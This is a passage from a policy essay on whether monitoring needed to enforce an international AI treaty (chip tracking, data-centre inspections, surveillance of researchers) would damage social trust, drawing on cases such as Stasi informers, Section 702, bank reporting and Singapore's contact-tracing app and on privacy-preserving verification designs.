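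| 4. Monitoring researchers | Thousands or tens of thousands of specialists | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| 5. Monitoring the general population | Everyone | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Strong |

Tracking chips has almost nothing in common with the harmful cases. It doesn't involve people informing on their friends, and the chip's owner knows about the check. If a network fault makes a chip fail a location test, the owner may face an inspection or lose a supplier, which is a business problem. The main risk is that a tracking device might do more than its maker admits. In July 2025, before any law required location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied having any. Such suspicion damages trust between governments and in companies, but it gives people no reason to doubt their neighbours.

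Company reporting is similar as long as the reports concern corporate ownership and volumes of computing. False accusations would be more common, because a supplier that fears a fine may turn away honest customers from a suspect region. But if companies adopted the log of computing jobs that Dean and Larsen propose and outsiders could read individual entries, a researcher whose name appears beside each experiment might avoid lawful work that resembles banned work. Users of AI might also become more careful about what they ask, as readers of Wikipedia seem to have done after the Snowden disclosures. If auditors read users' conversations after a company had promised them privacy, the deception would do harm as well as the reading.

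Data centre inspectors mostly observe technicians and guards who already work behind locked doors and on camera. Embedded evaluators observe individuals more closely, since they may hear what researchers say over lunch. But everyone knows who the evaluators are and whom they work for, so a researcher can decide what to tell them. If inspectors could read the data centre's traffic, however, they would be monitoring the public, even though their official target was the operator.

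Monitoring of researchers would open all five routes. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on whistleblowers. A whistleblower normally chooses to report an organisation's wrongdoing, which is very different from a friend secretly reporting to the police. The distinction is less clear when the offence is research, because the evidence might be an idea that one colleague described to another in conversation, and the person at risk would be the colleague who described it, not their employer. Secret police also often begin by asking people about their friends, and interviews about banned research would have to include some questions about who else was doing it.

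The offence would be hard to define. Work that researchers now publish and win prizes for would become illegal if it advanced general AI too far. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars, but the drafters have acknowledged that they don't yet have good answers about the details. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research. An engineer who independently discovered a useful trick could therefore look guilty. The treaty's channel for reporting accidental discoveries would help such people, but only if they trusted the agency enough to use it, which would be harder if it were also tracking their movements.

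The treaty would resemble Stasi surveillance in using colleagues as sources, leaving the boundaries of the offence vague and keeping some of the monitoring secret. It would still be very different overall, because its drafters want verification to be non-invasive and nothing in it resembles the Stasi's policy of spreading rumours to break up friendships.

Bostrom's freedom tags would expose everyone. A friend wearing one would record every conversation without choosing to inform, so people might not blame the friend. Social trust might then suffer less than it does under informers, but people would fear punishment more because nothing would go unrecorded. This comparison is speculative because no society has lived under such a system.

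### Harm to a profession and harm to a country

East Germany's 142,000 informers made up 0.84 per cent of its population. The same share of the US population of about 340 million would be 2.9 million informers. At the lower county average of 38 informers per 10,000 people, there would be 1.3 million.

Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. These people are spread over many countries. But even if there were 50,000 of them and they all lived in the United States, the treaty would monitor about one American in 6,800, whereas the Stasi could take an interest in anyone.

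Lichter and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation more informers lowered trust by about 0.1 standard deviations. The average East German county had 2.7 standard deviations more informers than a county with none, so the Stasi's full effect would be about 0.27 standard deviations if the relationship held all the way down to zero. As a rough calculation, if monitoring lowered researchers' trust by the same amount, and 40 in 100 of them had trusted most people before, about 27 in 100 would afterwards. That would be a severe loss for a profession whose members need to warn each other and the public about dangerous systems.

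Suppose the harm also reached 20 relatives and friends of each researcher, a million people in total, and was just as large for them. Average trust across the country would fall by about 0.0008 standard deviations, or four hundredths of a percentage point, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. The same calculation for level 5 gives the full 0.27 standard deviations, because everybody would be under surveillance.

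The calculation assumes the harm stays within the researchers' circles, and it might not. News of the Tuskegee study may have kept older Black men who had never met its victims away from doctors, though economists dispute the evidence. Many AI researchers in the United States were born in China. If investigators watched them more closely than others, the fear could spread through a much larger community, as it did among scientists during the China Initiative. The damage would also spread if officials lied about the monitoring and the press found out, because many people who aren't researchers would then have a reason to doubt the government.

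Even if monitoring covers only 50,000 people and its effect on national levels of trust is acceptable, it can still be unjust to those people. Supporters who say that monitoring researchers would not create a police state are probably right about the scale, but they still need to explain why officials should know where a researcher is.

### Inspectors at missile plants and reactors

Arms control is a milder precedent. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes this arrangement and the larger international systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries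 don't divert nuclear material into weapons, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

Such inspection avoids most of the features that did harm elsewhere. The inspectors are openly foreign or international officials, so no one mistakes them for friends. They check objects, and a violation leads to a dispute between governments instead of the arrest of a worker for a careless remark. The inspected country has agreed to the visits, and the missile treaty gave each side the same inspection rights.

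AI monitoring could still be used as cover for spying. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections could reassure each side but also gave the other a chance to spy, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without visits. The fear of spying was reasonable, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Daley expects the problem to be worse for AI, because a series of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Such spying mainly harms states and companies, but as in Pakistan, inspectors who turn out to be spies may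 lose the trust of people who had accepted them in good faith.

In nuclear power, too, inspecting a building can involve monitoring the people in it. American rules require plant operators to run background checks and random drug and alcohol tests on staff with access to sensitive areas, and to train them to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. These measures go some way towards level 4, although supporters of AI limits use nuclear power as their example of harmless regulation. The staff know the rules when they take the job, and the reports concern fitness to work at a reactor, so the practice is still very different from informing. Data centres under a strict AI agreement might adopt something similar.

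The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways. Because the same chips can do harmless or dangerous work, inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, and such judgements produce more false accusations than a test for a chemical does. The rules would also need frequent revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so a method that was legal last year might be illegal now. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn 500,000 to 3 million. AI companies would often want to hire the people qualified to inspect them. In such a small field, an inspector might be a former or future colleague, which makes inspection more personal than it was in Votkinsk.

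No well-known study has measured whether inspections at Votkinsk, in Utah or at nuclear plants changed how much local people trusted each other or their governments. Arms control researchers have mostly studied whether inspectors could catch cheating. Inspection could still have done harm that nobody measured. A survey would need about 1,600 people in each of two towns to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference in trust of 0.1 standard deviations between them, and it would have to begin before the inspectors arrived. In Votkinsk, the collapse of the Soviet Union three years after inspections began would have hidden any small effect.

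A large effect would have been easier to notice. Wherever informers operated, people left memoirs, files and lawsuits about them, and residents had every opportunity to complain about the inspectors in Utah. The absence of a comparable record after decades of nuclear safeguards is reasonable evidence that open inspection doesn't do damage on the Stasi's scale. It is much weaker evidence about inspection of a technology that ordinary people use for private conversations.

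### Monitoring that people want

Most Americans appear to favour slower AI development. In the autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent thought it was moving too fast, and in a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant slower progress. These questions were about speed and rules, and people can support limits on AI without supporting surveillance to enforce them. The polls are evidence of support for the goal, but only indirect evidence of support for inspections or for monitoring researchers.

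The pandemic provides better evidence on how people respond when a government enforces something they already favour. For *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, Schmelz (2020) asked 4,799 Germans in the spring of 2020 whether they would agree to use an app that tracked their contacts and warned them of possible infection. If the app was voluntary, 36 per cent fully agreed and 22 per cent did not agree at all. If the government made it compulsory and checked that people used it, 18 per cent fully agreed and 41 per cent did not agree at all. Enforcement made almost no difference to average support for wearing masks or limiting travel. Schmelz suggests that people may have objected to the app's intrusion on privacy. If so, the finding is a stronger argument against AI monitoring that collects personal data than against monitoring that counts chips.

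People who trusted the government objected less to enforcement, so a government that has lost the public's confidence will find monitoring harder to introduce. The share of Americans who trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time has not exceeded 30 per cent in Pew's surveys since 2007. But people who trusted others more objected more to enforcement. Schmelz thinks they may have taken it as a sign that the government didn't trust citizens to behave responsibly. Countries with high social trust may therefore have more to lose from heavy-handed enforcement, though their citizens would be more willing to cooperate voluntarily.

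People can oppose enforcement without becoming distrustful, though. As vaccines became available, more Germans opposed compulsory vaccination, but *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* reports that public trust remained high on average and that two-thirds still supported voluntary vaccination. A later paper, *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, warns that mandates might undermine trust in government, especially where it had promised not to impose them. A government that introduced a chip register with a promise never to monitor researchers would take the same risk if it later monitored them.

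The people who want AI monitoring are mostly not the people who would live under it. A majority can vote for inspections that affect a few thousand specialists, which makes the inspections legitimate to the public but not necessarily to the specialists. Nuclear workers accept checks as a condition of a job they chose, but AI researchers who trained for a decade before the rules changed would not have had that choice. Some of those researchers do want limits, and many who build the leading models signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for tools to slow development. Signing it does not mean they agree to be interviewed about their colleagues or to have officials record their whereabouts.

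## Whether limited monitoring would stay limited

Barnett and Hanson expect cheaper training to force regulators to monitor more than they first intended. Naam expects officials to find new uses for powers they already hold, which privacy scholars call purpose creep. Researchers have now measured how fast training is getting cheaper, and several older surveillance programmes show how purpose creep happens.

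### Dangerous abilities on smaller machines

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability. They combined 179 models' scores on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe, to estimate how much ability extra computing power adds. They credited the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed falls about sixfold a year, but their range runs from no fall to fiftyfold.

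Suppose training a system with some dangerous ability takes 10^25 operations today. The table applies the central estimate to a developer who wants to finish in 90 days. It assumes that each H100 chip runs at full speed throughout and costs about $31,000, in line with the half a million dollars that Scher and colleagues at MIRI give for sixteen chips.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips |
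|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 1,290 | $40 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 210 | $6.7 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 36 | $1.1 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 6 | $190,000 |

MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, so after about 15 months it would no longer prohibit this one, though the developer would still need approval. After two and a half years, the run would fit on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, and inspectors would have no registered machine to visit. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, reaching that point would take four years.

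The number of sites to watch grows as smaller clusters need monitoring. No government has a complete list of who owns AI chips, so the rate of growth is a guess. If the minimum size that needs monitoring falls to a sixth each year, and clusters a tenth of the size are ten times as common, a regulator who starts with 100 sites will have 600 after one year and 3,600 after two. Most of the added sites would belong to universities, hospitals and ordinary firms. Many such owners already exist. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together, including the AI labs within Google and Meta, probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

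The example may overstate how quickly small training runs become more efficient. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical case, one technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient and a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this, so they assumed the same rate of improvement at every scale.

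Pressure to lower the thresholds for the most advanced models has already begun. Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Since June, less than a year after California passed the law, Anthropic, which the law regulates, has recommended a threshold ten times lower, 10^25.

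On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Plan A, for example, would make developers publish their research, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had spoken only of most models. Its strongest models may have needed more compute, and the amount that dangerous abilities require is what matters. Outsiders can't determine that amount, because companies keep most of these figures secret.

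### Lower thresholds or limits on research

Covering only the models closest to the frontier would at least limit how many were monitored, though Hanson expected this approach to fail once the rules held the leaders back. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A rule that covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 15 new ones a year. Such a rule would suit Amodei's plan because the plan's waiting period is only 60 to 90 days. In that time, the operations needed for a given ability would fall by only a quarter to a third, even at the sixfold rate.

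*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use training compute as a first filter, update it over time, and combine it with other measures, such as tests of what a model can do. This would spare harmless models from close scrutiny. But regulators have to know that a model exists before they can test it, so the filter must still cover every machine that could produce a dangerous model.

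A government that wants to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands for decades must therefore either keep lowering the threshold or try to stop algorithms from improving. Lowering the threshold brings in more computer owners every year and eventually reaches machines in people's homes. Algorithms are ideas, so stopping their improvement means monitoring the people who work on them.

Scher and colleagues choose to restrict research, though they say they dislike having to. They argue that even steady progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if they could. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary operations about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of average progress. Another such jump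 might come with little warning. Researchers might also find a different approach to AI that needs far less computing power, and compute thresholds would not catch it.

On this argument, monitoring specialists makes it unnecessary to monitor everyone else. Scher and colleagues also expect delay to require more invasive measures, because if someone had already trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

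Robin Hanson replies on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people learn to control things mainly by handling examples of them, so a ban on powerful AI would slow the learning that might justify lifting it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving the problem of making AI systems safe. If Hanson is right, that could take a very long time. The monitoring would then have no natural end, and the technical pressure to expand it would keep growing as long as anyone kept improving algorithms.

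Another weakness of the research ban is that it depends on few people having the necessary skills, but AI systems have begun to do algorithmic research, and McCandlish expects this to speed up progress. If the existing models the treaty leaves in use can find better algorithms, anyone with access to one could do banned research, perhaps without much training. Enforcing the ban would then mean reading what people ask their AI systems to do. MIRI is right that falling thresholds would eventually cover household computers, but the research ban it proposes instead could also require monitoring ordinary people's conversations with AI systems.

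Scher and colleagues propose limiting the risk of authoritarianism through narrowly defined authority, joint control by several countries, and transparency. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people. The history of that surveillance shows how well legal limits have held.

### Bank reports and a threshold that stood still

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, mainly to catch tax evaders and organised criminals who hid money abroad. From 1972 the Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, and the threshold was still the same in 2025. Banks filed 20.8 million of these reports in 2023. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculated that if the threshold had risen with inflation, it would have been about 73,000 dollars in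 2023 and banks would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer reports.

The Supreme Court upheld the reporting rules in 1974. Justice Lewis Powell agreed, but warned that significantly extending them would raise difficult constitutional questions. Inflation then extended them to sums worth much less, without any official having to decide to do so.

Lawmakers and regulators also widened the system deliberately. Since 1996 banks have had to report suspicious-looking transactions, usually of 5,000 dollars or more, without telling the customer. They filed about 62,000 such reports in the first nine months, and financial firms of all kinds filed about 4.6 million in 2023. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress made counterterrorism one of the law's purposes. In March 2025 the Treasury lowered the cash-reporting threshold to 200 dollars for money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in 30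 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, and after lawsuits it raised the threshold to 1,000 dollars.

A threshold also creates a new offence, because the law has to forbid people from staying below it on purpose. Since 1986 it has been a crime to split up cash deposits to avoid a report. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed 278 cases in which the tax authority had seized money under this rule, and found that the money appeared to come from legal sources in 91 per cent of them. Many of the owners ran small businesses. A compute threshold would need a similar rule, which could catch researchers who ran small experiments for ordinary reasons.

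Fixed compute thresholds also catch more people over time, because chips get cheaper and training budgets grow. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But improving algorithms create pressure to lower it, and that pressure is far stronger than anything banks have faced. Prices took 51 years to rise about sevenfold, while the compute needed for a given ability falls about sevenfold in 13 months at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate.

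### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows American intelligence agencies to collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with the targets, and FBI agents can search for those Americans' messages without a warrant.

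The agents often broke the rules for such searches. A surveillance court opinion that the government released in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper ones, including searches for information on people arrested during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. This was a clear case of purpose creep, because Congress had authorised the programme to gather intelligence on foreigners.

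The programme also grew from about 89,000 targets in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025, according to the official estimate that *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites. The 2024 renewal widened the range of companies that must help to include providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The New York Times reported that the government wanted this change because of a secret dispute over whether the law covered a data centre. Some AI inspectors would also work in data centres.

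The FBI's searches for Americans under the programme did fall, by its own count, from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had tightened its rules from 2021, for example by requiring more approvals, and Congress wrote the FBI's procedures into law in 2024. The drop also followed a public scandal and came while Congress was deciding whether to renew the law behind the programme, which suggests that exposure and the risk of losing a power can restrain officials when internal rules alone do not.

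Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The House had passed a three-year extension in April (Nextgov, *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension*, 2026), but Congress enacted only short ones. The first lasted ten days, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed it in *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) as more time to win a warrant rule. Support among Democrats then collapsed after the president chose a mortgage official loyal to him to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension (ABC News, *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA*, 2026).

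The collection continued under a surveillance court order from March, which approved another year of it and remains unpublished. The agencies can rely on that approval until 17 March 2027. In November the administration asked Congress to restore the law, and some members of both parties want to do so through the annual defence bill, which may also carry the chip-tracking requirement. As of 18 November, the negotiators had not decided whether to include the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, notes that the Democratic majority arriving in January would be likely to reform the programme.

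### Singapore's contact-tracing app

Singapore released TraceTogether in March 2020. The app exchanged Bluetooth signals with nearby phones so health officials could find people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. Ministers told the public that they would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a home affairs minister told parliament that the police could also obtain it, because the criminal procedure code already let them demand any data for an investigation. The police had obtained TraceTogether data once, in a murder case. By then nearly 80 per cent of residents were using the app or a small device that did the same job.

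The minister in charge of the programme said he had not thought of the criminal procedure code when he gave his assurance. If so, nobody planned the change of purpose, and an older law applied to the new data as soon as the data existed. In February 2021, after public criticism, parliament restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. When the government wound the system down in 2023, it said it had deleted the data except for records from the murder case.

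Use of the app kept rising after the disclosure, but from May 2021 people needed it to enter shops and workplaces, so usage is a poor measure of their trust in the government. A clear prohibition does not always work either. German law barred the police from using data that customers gave restaurants for contact tracing, but in late 2021 police in Mainz obtained data on 21 people from the Luca app while investigating a death. Prosecutors later admitted they had no legal basis for this.

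### Why the phone-records programme ended

The National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records is the clearest example of a surveillance programme losing powers. In January 2014, after Edward Snowden had disclosed the programme, a federal oversight board reported finding no case in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection, and the legal provision behind it was due to expire on 1 June. Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the agency to request particular ones.

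In 2018 the agency deleted the records it had obtained under the narrower version since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It shut that version down as well in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020. The same board found that the system had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

The phone-records programme and Section 702 both became public through Snowden, faced expiry dates and angered civil liberties groups. They differed most in how useful officials found them. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702, and it has fought for the law at every renewal. Few officials were willing to fight as hard for the phone-records programme, which had produced almost nothing.

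### What the cases predict for AI monitoring

These cases probably overstate the danger, because surveillance programmes become famous through scandals. International nuclear safeguards are a useful contrast. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, governments drew up an additional protocol, adopted in 1997, that gave inspectors access to more places and required states to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle. This extended the inspections well beyond nuclear material, towards research. But each country had to agree to the protocol, which requires states to declare where projects are and what they involve. It has not led to the international agency tracking individual physicists.

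The American rules on AI chips grew from export limits to include company reporting in about four years, largely because the first rules left gaps that weakened them. Officials have also retreated once. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries, which the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January and which had not yet taken effect.

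Whether monitoring spreads to unrelated uses depends on how useful its records would be to other officials. A chip's location would be of little use to a tax inspector or a detective, though it might help trade negotiators. Individual entries in a log of computing jobs would interest spies and perhaps patent lawyers. Transcripts of people's conversations with AI would interest almost every police force, and the TraceTogether case suggests that existing laws would let some of them request the transcripts from the first day. Pressure for new uses should therefore be weak for chip tracking and strong for any inspection system that stores what users write.

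Groups under surveillance also differ in how well they can resist. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have lobbyists and lawyers, and they have publicly opposed many chip rules. The Americans whom FBI agents looked up did not know about it. AI researchers fall in between. Some are rich and well connected, but they are few, and most voters might not mind restrictions on them. Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty would let officials develop new ways of checking on researchers, much as Congress left the Treasury to decide which cash transactions banks must report.

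## Design features that could limit the damage

Officials tend to find new uses for records that help them, so the surest safeguard is not to create the records. Engineers are starting to work out how an inspector could check what a data centre did without reading anyone's work or conversations. Other safeguards limit whom inspectors watch, who may report whom, and how long anyone keeps the results. Evidence on how well these safeguards protect trust comes from other inspection systems, past scandals and surveys. Each safeguard also makes some kind of cheating easier to hide.

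### Checking a claim without seeing the data

Suppose an operator declares that a group of machines spent Tuesday answering customers' questions with an approved model and trained nothing new. An inspector who read the traffic could confirm this, but would also see the questions. The system that Cankaya proposed in June 2026 would use five steps to check the declaration without showing the inspector the questions.

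1. A small device on the network cable copies the traffic entering and leaving the machines. For each chunk it calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the original. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
2. The device sends the inspector only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and also receives a copy of everything the device sends, which confirms that nothing else has left the building.
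3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed computer room on the site that has no open connection to the outside. Computers there recalculate the hashes, and a mismatch means that the operator has changed or lost the data.
4. The same computers rerun the job with the declared model and settings. If the result matches the recorded output, the declared model did the work.
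5. Software checks the job against the agreed rules, such as whether the model was an approved one. The operator, the inspector and a third party each supply their own computers, and all of them must reach the same verdict before it leaves the room.

If the job passes, the inspector learns that it passed and nothing about who asked the question or what it was.

Random sampling keeps the amount of data small. If one job in a thousand broke the rules, 300 random checks would have a 26 per cent chance of finding a violation, and 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. At a site that handled ten million jobs a day, 3,000 checks would cover about one job in 3,300. Cankaya argues that this is enough to deter a government that wants its cheating to stay secret, because it would have to escape detection every time.

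In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system, in which rival governments would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre and run the checks there. The inspector could also keep the tests secret, since an operator who knew them could prepare work that passed and still broke the rules. The system could use new network devices or confidential computing, a feature of some chips that certifies which program ran and hides data even from the machine's owner while the chip processes it.

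Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration of this approach in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack points out that programmers can write code that keeps only the result, whereas a human inspector can't promise to forget what they saw. He thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against hackers working for the United States or China.

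Cankaya's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation produced the claimed result and reveals nothing else about it. The table shows how much of this exists.

| Part | What exists | What is still research |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Built into Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips | Protection against a major state's hackers |
| Network devices that hash traffic | Network taps are on sale, and stock exchanges use them | A version that rival states would both accept; tapping the fastest links inside a training cluster |
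| Exact reruns of AI jobs | Cankaya has reproduced a small model's calculations exactly | Doing the same quickly and for the largest models |
| Sealed rooms and neutral data centres | Simpler devices that check nuclear warheads without revealing their design | A secure room that can run large AI models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters | Speed, since one proof covering about 2,000 tokens took 13 minutes |

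Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They assume that developers will learn to spread training over many sites, so small data centres would need verification equipment too.

If inspectors can't read people's conversations with AI, users have less reason to fear punishment for what they write, and the police can't get the conversations from the inspectors. The main drawback of inspection methods that work this way is that they cover only the machines an inspector knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which sets out a design for a network device for such inspections, does not address undeclared chips. A meter on the electricity supply would collect even less information, but it would also prove less. According to *Can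 Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a meter can't by itself confirm that the declared work ran, and the operator controls both the speed of the chips and their idle power draw.

Cankaya's design hides the operator's data from a foreign inspector, but it does nothing to protect users from the operator or from their own government. It works this way because it assumes, as the worst case, that a government and all its companies are working together to deceive the inspector, who is trying to steal their secrets. Even a service that now stores nothing would have to keep users' conversations, or enough of them to reproduce the traffic, until the inspector could no longer ask for them.

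The sealed room could run any program the parties agreed on, including new programs on old data. Cankaya counts this as a strength, because a cheat couldn't predict future tests. It would also make it easy for governments that had built the room to look for forbidden training to search the same conversations for dissent later. One of Cankaya's example rules is a list of banned uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns, which no software can enforce without interpreting what people wrote. A safer agreement would allow only a short, fixed, public list of tests, covering which model ran, whether it was being trained and how much computing it used. Inspectors would then miss forbidden uses of approved models.

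### Open inspection of sites

Someone also has to prevent tampering with the network devices. Cankaya would use cameras, sensors or guards to record who enters a data centre and which equipment they touch. Protecting the public's conversations therefore means monitoring technicians more closely, though openly.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and reruns of declared work. At sensitive sites, more of the checking would be automatic and foreign inspectors would have less physical access. If no method could show that a group of chips was obeying the rules, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Inspectors would learn almost nothing private from chips that are off, but the owner couldn't use them.

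The treaty's notes cite American nuclear power as a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each plant, publishes their reports, and moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Declaring inspectors openly prevents the distrust that comes from betrayal and deception, and publishing the rules reduces the fear of punishment if they define offences narrowly. The best evidence that people tolerate such inspection is still that it has left no Stasi-like legacy of distrust around nuclear sites.

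Announced visits give operators who are cheating time to hide the evidence. Hashes make this less of a problem, because an operator who has already handed them over can't rewrite last week's work once a visit is announced. Until the equipment exists, governments would have to rely on visits alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready for use now, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

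Governments can also search for undeclared sites without recruiting anyone inside them. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest using satellite images, infrared sensors that detect waste heat, electricity data, customs records and reports of large purchases. A determined government could put a data centre underground, hide it in a power plant or pump the heat into a lake, so Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several methods.

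An agreement could go further and forbid inspectors to recruit secret sources and intelligence agencies to use inspectors as cover. After the CIA ran a sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan, its director imposed a similar restriction in 2013, ordering the agency to stop using vaccination programmes in its operations. The White House announced the change the next year. It is unclear how much this helped restore parents' confidence, and outsiders can't check whether an intelligence agency keeps such a promise.

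The ban would damage trust most where there is no building to find. A handful of people working on a forbidden algorithm give off no detectable heat, so a secret source among them might be the only way to catch them. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would rely partly on intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues think methods that depend on people are too unreliable, and raise too many security problems, to support an agreement alone, but they note that governments could set up these methods comparatively quickly. A government in a hurry might therefore begin with the methods most likely to damage trust.

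### Whistleblowers and informers

Some violations will come to light only if an insider reports them. Stasi informers reported on their friends for years under an officer's direction, whereas a whistleblower chooses to report something an organisation has done, often only once, and the law usually forbids the employer to retaliate. Colleagues may feel betrayed by a whistleblower too, but knowing that someone might report an illegal training run gives them no reason to hide their political opinions or private lives from each other.

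Wasil and colleagues want governments to protect AI whistleblowers by law, pay them for verified information and give them secure, anonymous channels. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money received 83 million dollars after a settlement of 415 million. Payment could tempt people to collect material on their colleagues, or to let a violation grow before reporting it in the hope of a larger reward. Paying only for evidence against organisations would reduce the first temptation but not the second.

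A government that was cheating could cut its employees off from outside authorities, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff. If inspectors speak to everyone, or to people they pick at random, the employer can't tell who reported a violation. But inspectors could start asking who is friends with whom and who has been discussing banned ideas. A published list of permitted questions, such as which machines ran last month and who supplied them, would help prevent this, but it would also stop inspectors from asking about research that needs no large machines.

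Voluntary reporting works best against large projects. If 200 people know about an illegal training run and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. If only five people know, the chance is below 10 per cent. Governments that worry about small groups may therefore be tempted to make reporting compulsory.

### When citizens have a duty to report

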